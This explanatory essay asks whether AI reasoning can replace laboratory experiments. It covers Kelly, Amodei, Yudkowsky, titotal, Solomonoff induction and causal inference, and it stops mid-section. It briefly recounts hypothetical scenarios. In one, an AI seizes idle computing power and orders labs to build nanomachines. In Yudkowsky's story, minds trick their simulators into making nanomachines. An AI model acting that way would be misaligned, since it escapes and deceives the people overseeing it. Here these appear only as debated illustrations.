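# Can intelligence replace physical experiments in science and technology?

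## What the dispute is about and who holds what

Scientists learn partly by reasoning and partly by measuring things in laboratories, clinics and particle accelerators. Measuring is often slow and expensive, while reasoning is getting cheaper because AI systems can now do much of it. This has led to a dispute over how far better reasoning could replace physical experiments. Some writers hold that a sufficiently intelligent mind could draw most answers from existing data. Others hold that many answers are not in any dataset yet and must come from experiments whose speed is limited by the cells, patients and machines involved. Forecasts of how fast AI will change medicine and technology depend heavily on who is right.

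Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Approved drugs slow the disease but do not reverse it. To develop a better drug, researchers have to find a target (something in the body for the drug to act on), design a molecule that acts on it, make the molecule, test it in cells and animals, and then test it in people, first for safety and later for whether it works.

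Thinking can plausibly shorten the search for a drug target and the design of the molecule. *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (Insilico Medicine, 2026) describes a drug candidate for this disease whose target and structure both came from AI software. Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* reports that these two steps took roughly 18 months. Insilico says they take two and a half to four years with traditional methods.

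Testing in people is slower. The final-stage trial will enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks. It opened for recruitment in September 2026, and Heffernan gives October 2029 as the estimated date for its main data. The 52 weeks can't be shortened, because the trial measures lung function over a year. Most of the other two years presumably goes on finding and enrolling patients, and greater intelligence might shorten that through better planning.

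### Terms, and three claims that people run together

In this dispute, intelligence means the ability to draw correct conclusions and make good plans from given information. More intelligence can mean a better reasoner, a faster one, or more of them working at once. These don't always help with the same tasks. For example, ten thousand copies of an average analyst could read every paper on lung scarring without any of them having the key idea.

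Observation means recording what happens without interfering, as when a clinic logs which patients decline and what they used to inhale at work. An experiment, or intervention, deliberately changes something in the physical world and measures the result, for example by giving half the patients a drug and half a placebo. A simulation uses a model of a system to compute what the system would do, instead of measuring it. Chemists can simulate how a molecule fits its target, but biologists can't simulate how a scarred lung changes over a year because, as Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* points out, they don't have the equations, unlike meteorologists.

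Someone who thinks that AI will reason its way past the laboratory may believe any of the following:

- Science needs no new data. The answer already lies in existing records, and a good enough reasoner could extract it.
- Each result needs fewer experiments. Some new data are necessary, but a better reasoner gets by with ten trials where people would have run a thousand.
- The remaining experiments take little calendar time. However many there are, somebody can run them quickly or side by side.

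These can differ greatly, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a result takes a thousand experiments of a year each, none of which depends on any other. With enough laboratories, they can all be done in one year. If a brilliant planner cuts the thousand to ten, but each of the ten depends on the result of the one before, the work takes ten years. The total time depends on the longest chain of serial experiments (those that must follow one another) and on how long each experiment takes. The number of experiments mostly affects the cost.

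### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave sceptics the word "thinkism" for the view they oppose, in a 2008 essay of that name on his blog, The Technium. He was arguing against the Singularity, the idea that a smarter-than-human AI would build still smarter ones and soon solve every technical problem. He quotes one version of it from an essay by the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with superintelligent AI. In that scenario, a new AI absorbs the internet's idle computing power within hours, and a few hours later it can design artificial proteins at will. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier brings proteins that, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny sound-controlled device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly imagined such an AI arriving on 12 February 2045, the 97th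 birthday of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly wrote that the scenario rests on "a confusion between intelligence and work". He uses "thinkism" for the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it, and he makes two arguments against it. The first is that thinking cannot supply missing data. Nobody will learn how a cell ages by reading and contemplating the whole scientific literature, because the necessary experiments have not been done yet: "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. The second is that faster thinking does not speed up experiments on living things, which take days, months or years because cells metabolise at their own speed. Kelly anticipated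 the reply that one could simulate the cell and run the simulation fast. He answered that somebody would still have to check the simulation against real cells, and that this checking could go no faster than the cells do.

He conceded that AI would speed up science, he hoped significantly, and would ask questions that no human would ask. But he ruled out instant discovery in the hour, day or year of the AI's arrival.

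Kelly's argument about calendar time is solid when the quantity being measured is itself a length of time, as in studies of ageing or survival. His argument about data is plausible for the questions he picks, though he only asserts that the literature lacks the answers, and nobody has read all of it to check. His argument about the number of experiments is weak, because he says science needs "tons" of them but gives no reason why a much better planner would need as many as people do.

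The nanodevice scenario depends on that gap. The AI in the story still has to place orders and wait two days for a delivery, but every protein works as designed, without prototypes. It is unclear whether anyone could know enough chemistry in advance to manage that, and the slow metabolism of cells has no bearing on the question.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, challenges the same point. It treats how much a reasoner can conclude from given data as a separate question from whether anyone can speed up experiments, and suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to uncover. It supports this mostly by analogy. For instance, half the people in one study recognised Napoleon in a portrait of six by seven pixels, but they had seen Napoleon before, so most of the information was already in their heads.

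Kelly later restated his view in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy*. He dropped the nanodevices and the 2045 date but kept the ageing cell and nuclear fusion. He now argues more broadly that people overrate IQ, and that solving problems also takes persistence, imagination, intuition, experience and data. "Intelligence is needed but is not sufficient," he writes. This is harder to disagree with, partly because it commits him to less. Imagination and intuition are arguably parts of intelligence, and an AI company could promise to supply those too. Without those two, the core of the 2008 argument remains, which is the need for data and the time it takes to collect them.

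### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between the camps in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He asks readers to assume an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each at ten to a hundred times human speed. It would have no body but could direct laboratory equipment and people through a computer.

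Amodei rejects two extreme views of what would follow. The first is that the AI would transform the world within seconds or days. He thinks the time it takes to build hardware and run biological experiments rules this out. The second is that real-world data or social factors already limit progress so much that extra intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias with raising the second view as a serious concern, but doubts that either fully believes it.

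To get at what lies between, Amodei borrows a question from economics. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra progress comes from extra intelligence when everything else stays fixed. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots, and extra intelligence likewise adds little when some other input is the bottleneck, meaning that its scarcity limits progress however plentiful the rest are. Amodei lists five possible bottlenecks.

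- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, people take time to answer, and many experiments must come in sequence. A project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence reduces.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose among them. Amodei is not sure that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
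- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound. If an error grows tenfold every day, then measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely buys three more days of forecast.
- Constraints from humans. These include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei's examples of technologies that work but that regulation or misplaced fear held back include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
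- Physical laws. Nothing outruns light, and erasing a bit of information costs a minimum amount of energy.

Speed, data and complexity bear most directly on whether thought can replace experiment, and Amodei finds that they are linked in biology. Because the body has so many interacting parts, data that isolate one effect from thousands of confounding ones are rare, and collecting them usually requires slow experiments.

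Amodei disagrees with Kelly about how the limits change over time, because he thinks intelligence can be used to reduce them. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, build a bigger accelerator, or make human trials cheaper and less often necessary. So he expects the other factors to hold intelligence back heavily at first, but less and less as it is used to get around all of them except physical law. The AI he describes does all of a biologist's work, including experiments, rather than only analysing other people's data.

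Amodei guesses that 50 to 100 years of biological progress would then fit into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of 100 years in a single year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. Progress in the 1,000-year scenario is at least as fast as in the 100-year one, but his position is consistent if the obstacle is a chain of experiments that takes several years whatever anyone does, while almost any amount of other work can run in parallel. If so, Amodei and Kelly agree that there is a minimum calendar time and disagree about how long it is.

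Amodei calls all of these numbers guesses, and his company sells the kind of AI they are about. In a 2026 post quoted by Transformer, he conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises.

Readers who expect more from AI made the opposite complaint, that Amodei gives no reason why much smarter systems could not get around more of the limits, and sooner. In a footnote, Amodei grants that AI will keep getting smarter but replies that factors other than intelligence will limit the effect. Whether those limits would hold is the point in dispute, because AI could apply many times more intellectual labour to a problem than all of civilisation has so far. If AI developed dexterous robots or working nanotechnology early, those would speed up the experiments too.

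This seems right, since a list of obstacles does not prove that nobody can get round them. But the ways round them may not be quick, and some still require the slow experiment. For lung fibrosis, the obvious shortcut would be a blood marker that shows within a month how the lungs will fare over a year. To find out whether the marker is reliable, somebody has to follow patients for the full year at least once, unless an old trial happened to store the right blood samples. Transformer describes the same problem in cancer research, where AI could help validate such markers but the data would have to come from human trials at their current pace. The first drug would take the full time to test, but later ones might not. That is closer to Amodei's picture, in which the limits loosen over years, than to one in which they vanish at once.

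### The other parties, and the evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on superintelligence, comes closest to the view that existing data suffice. In *That Alien Message*, he claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, he and Nate Soares grant that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that thinking can replace many tests and speed up others. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say it is more likely than not that a century of technological progress will happen within a decade, even allowing for scarce laboratory equipment and experiments that must be done one after another.

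On the sceptical side, Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, notes in Transformer that improving a drug's odds of working does not make it faster to prove that it works. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* adds that most AI systems in drug development learn from cells and animals, which are an imperfect guide to people. A July 2026 Semafor newsletter describes a different hope, that progress will come from robot-run laboratories taking measurements day and night on an enormous scale, and from pattern recognition rather than anything much like understanding.

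No single kind of evidence can settle this dispute. The theory of inference can establish what any reasoner, however clever, could learn from a given set of data, and when an intervention is necessary. Work on simulation offers evidence about how often computation can replace measurement. Historically, some discoveries had to wait for an experiment and others only for an idea. Detailed designs for machines that nobody can yet build test how far a planner can get with known physics. More direct measurements come from tests of whether AI systems can rediscover laws of nature, laboratory checks of AI predictions, and trials of AI-designed drugs, though all of these concern existing AI systems. Economists try to estimate the overall rate of progress, and their answers depend heavily on their assumptions about how easily thought can substitute for laboratory work.

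## How much can be inferred from data already in hand

The standard theory of learning from data is Bayesian updating. A reasoner gives each hypothesis a starting probability. After an observation, the reasoner multiplies each hypothesis's probability by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

A drawer holds nine fair coins and one trick coin that lands heads with probability 0.75. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it. Before the toss, the odds are 9 to 1 against it being the trick coin. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For heads it is 0.75 divided by 0.5, or 1.5 in favour of the trick coin. One head therefore shortens the odds to 6 to 1 against. Ten heads in a row would multiply the original odds in favour of the trick coin by about 58,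 bringing them to a little over 6 to 1 in favour.

When the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged, however intelligent the reasoner. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives a simple example. Someone mentions having three siblings, the first male and the second female. From that statement alone, no one could do better than even odds on the sex of the third.

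Theorists measure evidence in bits. One bit is enough to rule out half of a set of equally likely hypotheses, so picking one out of a billion takes about 30 bits, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel, holds more than seven million bits. By this count alone, a single frame would hold enough information to settle nearly any question.

The same arithmetic shows how many observations better use of evidence could save. A reasoner who rules out half the remaining hypotheses with each observation needs 30 observations to get from a billion hypotheses to one. One who rules out a quarter each time needs 72, and one who rules out 2 per cent needs about a thousand. So a gap as wide as the one *Think Twice* suggested, ten experiments against a thousand, is possible if people waste most of what they could learn from each experiment, though whether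 they do is an empirical question.

### A perfect reasoner that nobody can build

In the coin example the two hypotheses were given, but scientists have to think of their own. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a reasoner that has already thought of every hypothesis. His method, Solomonoff induction, uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts about a thousand times less probable. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formula. The probability P(x) of a string x is the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x, and the probability that the symbol a comes next is P(xa)/P(x).

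Such a reasoner would learn quickly if the world follows simple laws. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why. The reasoner's forecast is a weighted mixture of all the candidate forecasts, so if the true law has starting weight w, the mixture gives any run of data at least w times the probability that the true law gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the total penalty for not having known the law in advance is at most −log₂ w bits, however long the data go on. For a law with a starting weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰, the limit is 3,000 bits. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts a similar limit that Solomonoff proved, in which the complexity of the true law caps the total squared error of the predictions.

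*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that the guarantee holds only if the data are sufficiently longer than the description of whatever generates them. Some defenders of the optimistic view guess that a program for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, would take only a few thousand bits, far fewer than the millions in a picture. But a description of what generates a webcam picture must also cover the camera, the lighting and the shape of every leaf in view, and these take up most of the bits. The guarantee also covers only prediction, so if two laws predict the same pixels, the reasoner never learns which is true.

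The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so "short" is not a fixed quantity. The choice of language matters less as data accumulates, but Sterkenburg points out that for any particular string of data, switching languages can change the answer by any amount. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) strongly favours the method but concedes that it may do worse than other methods on short sequences, and recommends giving it prior knowledge.

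No computer can run it, either. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computer program could eventually learn to predict every sequence of 0s and 1s that follows a computable rule. Someone could then build a sequence by running the program at each step and writing down a digit to which the program assigns no higher probability than the other. This procedure is itself a computable rule, but the program never learns to predict the sequence it produces, so no such program can exist.

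*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that people can still write programs that approximate Solomonoff induction, for instance by limiting how long they search for short descriptions, but these programs lose the full guarantee. Solomonoff induction is therefore best taken as an upper limit on what anyone could extract from data, and a real AI might fall far short of it.

### The stars that flickered

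Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, published on 22 May 2008, is a story about the most that can be inferred from data already in hand. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by present standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars start to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one star every second. People read the changes as bits. After five hours they notice that the message nearly repeats every 16,384 bits, which suggests the rows of a grid. The grid is complete after seven weeks, at 4,194,304 bits.

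After years of analysis, two main theories remain. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits fit the first theory and rule out the leading versions of the second. The third grid contains information about acceleration and requires a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

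The grids are frames of something like a film, sent by beings who are powerful but slow and not very clever. They seem to be running humanity's universe as a simulation. Over millions of years the humans work out the senders' psychology and biochemistry. They get onto the senders' internet and trick one of them into making nanomachines. All of this takes three days in the senders' time. The nanomachines are made by much the same mail-order route as in the scenario Kelly mocked that same year.

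In the analogy, the senders stand for people and the humans stand for a superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He accepts that data limit what anyone can conclude, and he states the limits correctly. One more bit cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, a redundant message carries no more than its compressed version, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity provides no information about it. He complains that people hear "there is a limit" and assume it must be near human performance.

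In a sentence that people argue about, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame. The theory would perhaps not be its dominant hypothesis, compared with Newton's mechanics, but it would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". He added that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

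The number is presumably three because two positions give a speed and three give a change of speed, which is an acceleration. Checking that the acceleration is constant takes a fourth position. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later post on the same forum, gives a milder summary, in which a huge team of physicists and cryptographers gets something comparable to Galileo's law of falling bodies from a frame or two.

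The story supports the need for new data more than its moral suggests. A planet full of Einsteins studied four million bits for ten years but did not settle which of two theories was right until they received 128 more. They also had their own world's physics and mathematics to draw ideas from.

### titotal's reply

In April 2023 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, wrote a detailed reply to the sentence about the apple. titotal begins by conceding that the first picture rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the shift in its markings could reveal that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame could reveal acceleration.

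After that, the returns fall off quickly, because each frame is almost a copy of the one before. Once twenty frames have shown a steady acceleration, the twenty-first is predictable and adds almost no information. More pixels don't necessarily add information either. titotal points out that a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-dark room with the lens cap on records little more than a Game Boy camera would.

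In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but the attraction between two falling apples is far too weak to see. Apples dropped side by side fall straight down with no visible movement towards each other, so they look like evidence against the theory. For apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and each accelerates towards the other at about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. titotal's post gives an acceleration about ten times smaller, apparently because titotal forgot to divide the force by the mass of the apple. At the corrected acceleration, each apple moves about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, rather than the post's tenth of a nanometre. Left alone in empty space, the two would meet after about 30 hours, rather than five days. The correction doesn't affect the argument, since a webcam pixel covers something like a millimetre.

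A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times the gravitational force between two apples. Averaging over many videos would cancel the breeze's effect only if the breeze varied randomly with respect to the thing being measured. But two apples side by side change the flow of air around them, possibly in a way that draws them together very slightly. This would confound the measurement, and more footage of the same kind would make the wrong answer more precise. As titotal says, nobody measures the gravitational attraction between such small objects by accident. When Henry Cavendish measured it between balls in a laboratory in the 1790s, he needed a 160 kg ball, a balance that turned a tiny force into a visible twist, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

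Many other laws fit the film. The camera may be on an accelerating spaceship. The ground may pull on everything with a constant force, or objects may have some hidden property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10^25 times heavier than the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. A reasoner who prefers simple explanations would rank that low. Even one who guessed that masses attract could not check whether the force falls with the square of the distance or the cube without measuring it at different distances.

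General relativity would be even harder to infer from a film of an apple, because the film shows neither of the two effects that titotal cites as favouring it over Newton's theory. One is a slow drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree, beyond what Newton's theory predicts (the post says 38). The other is the bending of starlight that grazes the Sun, by 1.75 arcseconds.

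The difficulty can be expressed in likelihood ratios. One hypothesis about an apple that drops two metres is that its acceleration is constant. Another is that it follows Newton's law, under which gravity strengthens slightly as the apple nears the centre of the Earth. Over a height h, the strength of gravity changes by a fraction of about 2h/R, where R is the radius of the Earth. For two metres that is 4 divided by 6.4 million, or about 6 parts in ten million. If both hypotheses start with the same gravity at the top, their predictions of the apple's position differ by about 0.2 micrometres at the bottom.

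If the camera has 1,000 pixels to cover the two metres, and careful analysis can place the apple to within a tenth of a pixel, or 0.2 millimetres, the two predictions differ by a thousandth of the measurement error. One reading at the bottom gives a likelihood ratio of around 1.001 or 0.999, depending on the direction of the error. Someone who started out thinking constant acceleration a thousand times more probable, because it is simpler, would still think so afterwards. Moving from even odds to a thousand to one would take more than ten million drops, even with independent errors, an exactly known value for gravity at the top, and no air. Air resistance near the bottom is a few per cent of the apple's weight, which is tens of thousands of times the effect in question. Relativity's corrections to Newton at the Earth's surface are only about one part in a billion.

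### What the defenders say

The first defence is that considering a hypothesis is different from believing it. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would give relativity a fairly high probability, but admits that the sentence has other readings. If it means only that the reasoner would consider relativity, the frames of the apple are irrelevant, because a Solomonoff reasoner has every computable theory on its list before it sees the first one. Random typing might also produce the equations.

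Yudkowsky presumably meant something in between, that the frames would put relativity among the few theories worth working on. Some defenders add that relativity is compact for a mind familiar with the geometry of curved spaces, so it might start out at least as plausible as Newton's theory. That could well be true, and it would help relativity against Newton's theory, but not against constant acceleration, which is shorter than either and fits the film just as well. Falling objects do offer one real clue to relativity, which is that heavy and light ones accelerate alike. Einstein made much of this clue, but three frames of one apple don't contain it.

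Another defence is that a photograph records much more than the apple's path. It also shows shadows, colour fringes from the lens and perhaps light bending through drops of water. A good enough reasoner might get from optics to electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. This defence is harder to dismiss, because nobody can list everything a photograph contains. titotal answers that a colour camera reduces the spectrum to three numbers, and that even a reasoner who recovered the spectrum would not know the temperature it depends on. The pictures of an apple and some grass in titotal's post are actually computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a reasoner who confidently deduced relativity from them would be wrong about the world that produced them.

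The defence that matters most in practice is that a real AI would start with the whole scientific literature rather than three frames. titotal agrees that a real system would be far less constrained than the one in the thought experiment. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* goes further and doubts that a superintelligence without any knowledge could exist, because it holds that intelligence consists largely of patterns stored from earlier learning.

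That post also distinguishes between what follows from the data and what anyone could work out in the time available. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but trying every route would take longer than the age of the universe. Mathematicians have used much cleverer methods to find provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. Better thinking can therefore recover a lot of what brute force cannot, though it cannot recover information that the map leaves out.

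Yudkowsky's more recent example uses better data than the webcam's. In material written for If Anyone Builds It, he and Soares argue that careful thinkers could tell general relativity was right before anyone tested it on new observations, because it accounted for the known drift in Mercury's orbit. They see the insistence on new observations as a crutch for a civilisation whose scientists are prone to hindsight bias and cheating. The likelihood ratio here was far from 1, since Einstein's theory predicted the right amount of drift and Newton's predicted none without some extra unseen matter. So old data can decide between theories that disagree about them. In this case, the old data came from very precise telescope measurements made over a long period.

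Titotal is right about the sentence on the apple, unless that sentence is read so weakly that it means almost nothing. Yudkowsky's broader point holds up better, because the limits on inference do lie far above what people achieve, and titotal doesn't estimate how much more a better reasoner could learn from the millions of papers and datasets that scientists have already produced. That matters much more than how much could be learned from three frames, and neither side has measured it. For any particular question, such as why lungs scar, how much can be inferred depends on whether existing records contain observations that would distinguish between the competing explanations.

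### Laws that fit equally well

A likelihood ratio can be near 1 because the measurement is too coarse, as with the falling apple and Newton's law, and a good enough instrument would fix that. It can also be near 1 because two laws imply exactly the same data, in which case even perfect measurement would not help. Statisticians call a law identifiable if enough data of the available kind could single it out. If a law is not identifiable, the one that a program learns may be "one of many indistinguishable alternatives", according to *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* (2026).

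*Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (Scholl, Bacho and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the study of waves. A single hump that travels without changing shape can solve both the Korteweg–De Vries equation, in which taller humps travel faster, and a much simpler equation in which every wave travels at the same speed. Even a flawless recording of that hump, however long, can't show which equation governs the wave, but a recording of a second hump of a different height would.

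The apple has the same problem, even with a perfect camera and no air. Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) prove in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* that if a system conserves some quantity, such as energy, no finite number of recorded paths can single out its law among all analytic (very smooth) laws. For example, under the ordinary law, the apple accelerates downwards at g, and its energy per kilogram, E = ½v² + gh, stays at its starting value E₀ throughout the fall. A rival law could add an extra acceleration of k(E − E₀), where k is any nonzero number. Because E − E₀ is zero throughout this fall, both laws produce the same film, but they make different predictions for an apple dropped from a different height. Filming a second drop would rule out this rival, but multiplying the extra term by (E − E₁), where E₁ is the second drop's energy per kilogram, gives a new rival that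 fits both films. The same step can be repeated for any number of drops.

Shumaylov and colleagues proved that a single path of the Lorenz system, a chaotic, simplified model of convection, is enough to determine the system's law because the path wanders so widely. But they conclude that for systems that conserve energy, the reasoner needs some prior knowledge that narrows down the candidate equations.

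A preference for simpler laws cannot reliably supply that knowledge. It leads Solomonoff's reasoner, like any sensible physicist, to reject the extra bracket, which makes the law longer and explains nothing. But it also leads the reasoner to wrongly prefer constant acceleration to Newton's law, and nothing in the film shows which of the two situations the reasoner is in.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. The evidence fits several theories, and reasoning from it alone cannot settle which is right. A more intelligent reasoner would come up with more and better rival theories, and would be good at working out where their predictions differ. If the camera is on a steadily accelerating spaceship, gravity should be almost exactly the same a few kilometres higher up. If a planet is pulling on the apple, gravity three kilometres up should be weaker by up to a tenth of a per cent,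 enough to make a pendulum clock lose around half a minute a day. A reasoner could work out both predictions without an experiment, but somebody would have to take a clock up a mountain to find out which is correct.

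## Why some questions need experiments, and how few can suffice

Hospital records, like the film of the apple, can fit two explanations equally well. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them mildly ill and half severely. A new drug has no effect, so 90 per cent of the mild cases and 50 per cent of the severe ones survive whether or not they take it. But the doctors worry that weak patients will not tolerate the drug, so they give it to 400 of the mild cases and only 100 of the severe ones.

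| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild cases | 360 of 400 survived | 90 of 100 survived |
| Severe cases | 50 of 100 survived | 200 of 400 survived |
| Everyone | 410 of 500 (82%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |

Someone who sees only the bottom row will think that the drug raises survival by 24 percentage points. This error comes from confounding, in which a hidden common cause makes two things vary together even though neither causes the other. Here the hidden cause is how ill the patients were. If a coin toss decided who got the drug, as in a randomised trial, both groups would contain about the same number of severe cases, and about 70 per cent of each group would survive.

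If the doctors recorded how ill each patient was, an analyst can compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill, find no difference and skip the trial. Without that information, the records fit a useless drug and a drug that raises survival from 58 to 82 per cent equally well. The likelihood ratio between these hypotheses is 1, and a million more records of the same kind wouldn't change it.

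Something similar happened in the Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had already had a heart attack. *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project* (Murray and Hernán, 2018) analysed the 2,787 men who received a placebo. In a simple comparison, men who took at least 80 per cent of their pills had a five-year death rate 10.9 percentage points lower than men who took fewer. The pills presumably did nothing, so the two groups must have differed in other ways. In the randomised comparison, which avoided this problem, 20.0 per cent of the men given clofibrate, one of the real drugs, died, compared with 20.9 per cent of those given the placebo.

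Better analysis of the same data removed most of the illusion. Murray and Hernán adjusted for 39 facts about each man at the start and for changes in his health between visits. Their first attempt cut the gap to 2.5 points, and their second cut it to almost zero. This was a real success without a new experiment, but the margin of error on the final figure is about 12 points either way. They also knew what the answer should be. It would have been much harder to tell whether the adjustment had worked for a drug whose effect nobody knew.

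### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, distinguishes seeing from doing. The chance of survival among people who happened to take a drug is P(survival | drug), and the records are enough to calculate it. The chance of survival if everybody were given the drug is P(survival | do(drug)). In the hospital above, these are 82 and 70 per cent. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop whose sales data show how often people who buy toothpaste also buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled the price, because customers would react to the change.

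Observational data can even lead to the opposite conclusion from an experiment. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug that saves people with a natural resistance to a disease and kills everyone else. Doctors give it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant people have. In the records, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. But if everyone took it, 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody did, 40 per cent would.

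Bareinboim and colleagues also prove a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. They define a causal model as a set of variables with a rule for how each one depends on the others and on chance. For almost every such model, observational data leave some questions about interventions open. Here "almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. In fact, observational data leave some question about interventions open for every model, because there is always another model that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. If the variables are correlated, for instance, the other model can have one hidden cause that affects all of them, while none of them affects any other.

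More intelligence doesn't help with this. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a reasoner who can represent only observational facts will not arrive at causal ones, however much computing time or data they have.

The absence of a correlation can mislead too. In another of their examples, half the patients take a treatment, half recover, and treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. The treatment may be useless, or it may be one that would help a quarter of all patients, none of whom take it. In the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent.

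*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information observation can leave out. One of its examples amounts to a master switch, ten relays and ten lamps, which are either all on or all off unless someone intervenes. Any relay may be wired to any lamp, so there are 100 possible wires and 2¹⁰⁰ possible wiring diagrams. All of these diagrams produce the same observations, so an observer can only guess which is right, however long they watch. But forcing a relay off reveals which lamps depend on it, so ten interventions, one per relay, reveal the whole diagram. Fewer than ten can't always be enough, because each intervention gives only ten yes-or-no answers, one per lamp, and there are 100 possible wires to check.

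Variables in real systems rarely move together so perfectly. Emadi also shows that almost nothing is missing if each variable has its own independent source of noise, every combination of values sometimes occurs, and the observer already knows which variables directly affect which.

### Assumptions that rescue observational data

Observational data can support causal conclusions when a reasoner adds assumptions, as the relay example suggests. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that their theorem is compatible with this. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) likewise defines its field as needing assumptions beyond those for studying associations.

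Analysts most often assume that they have data on all the important common causes, such as how ill the hospital's patients are. Another assumption is that patients got the drug or not by chance, which is called a natural experiment. If the hospital ran out of the drug for a month, an analyst could compare that month's patients with the next month's. This works only if the two groups were otherwise alike and nothing else changed.

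Assumptions about the form of a relationship can also help identify causes. Suppose one quantity is the roll of a die, and another is that roll plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. Each roll has two equally likely totals. Most totals have two possible rolls, but a total of 1 or 7 has only one. This asymmetry shows that the roll affects the total and not the reverse, as long as the noise (here, the coin toss) is independent of the cause. In *Experimental Indistinguishability of Causal Structures*, Eberhardt (2013) recounts a proof that observation alone can identify a whole network of causes if all the effects are linear, the noise doesn't follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes.

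In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) conclude that statistical methods cannot verify assumptions strong enough to support causal inferences. Those assumptions need other support, such as an experiment or knowledge of how the system works.

Known mechanisms probably matter most for a very capable AI. Someone who knows the equations of a planetary system can calculate the effect of pushing a planet, even though nobody has pushed one. Bareinboim and colleagues say this is possible in parts of physics and molecular biology. The theorem therefore shows that a reasoner needs causal knowledge from somewhere, but not that it needs a new experiment. The scientific literature already contains the results of many interventions, so an AI that has read it does not start from observation alone. The theorem is a strong objection to learning medicine from hospital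 records alone, but a much weaker one if the AI can also draw on a century of laboratory work.

### How few experiments can be enough

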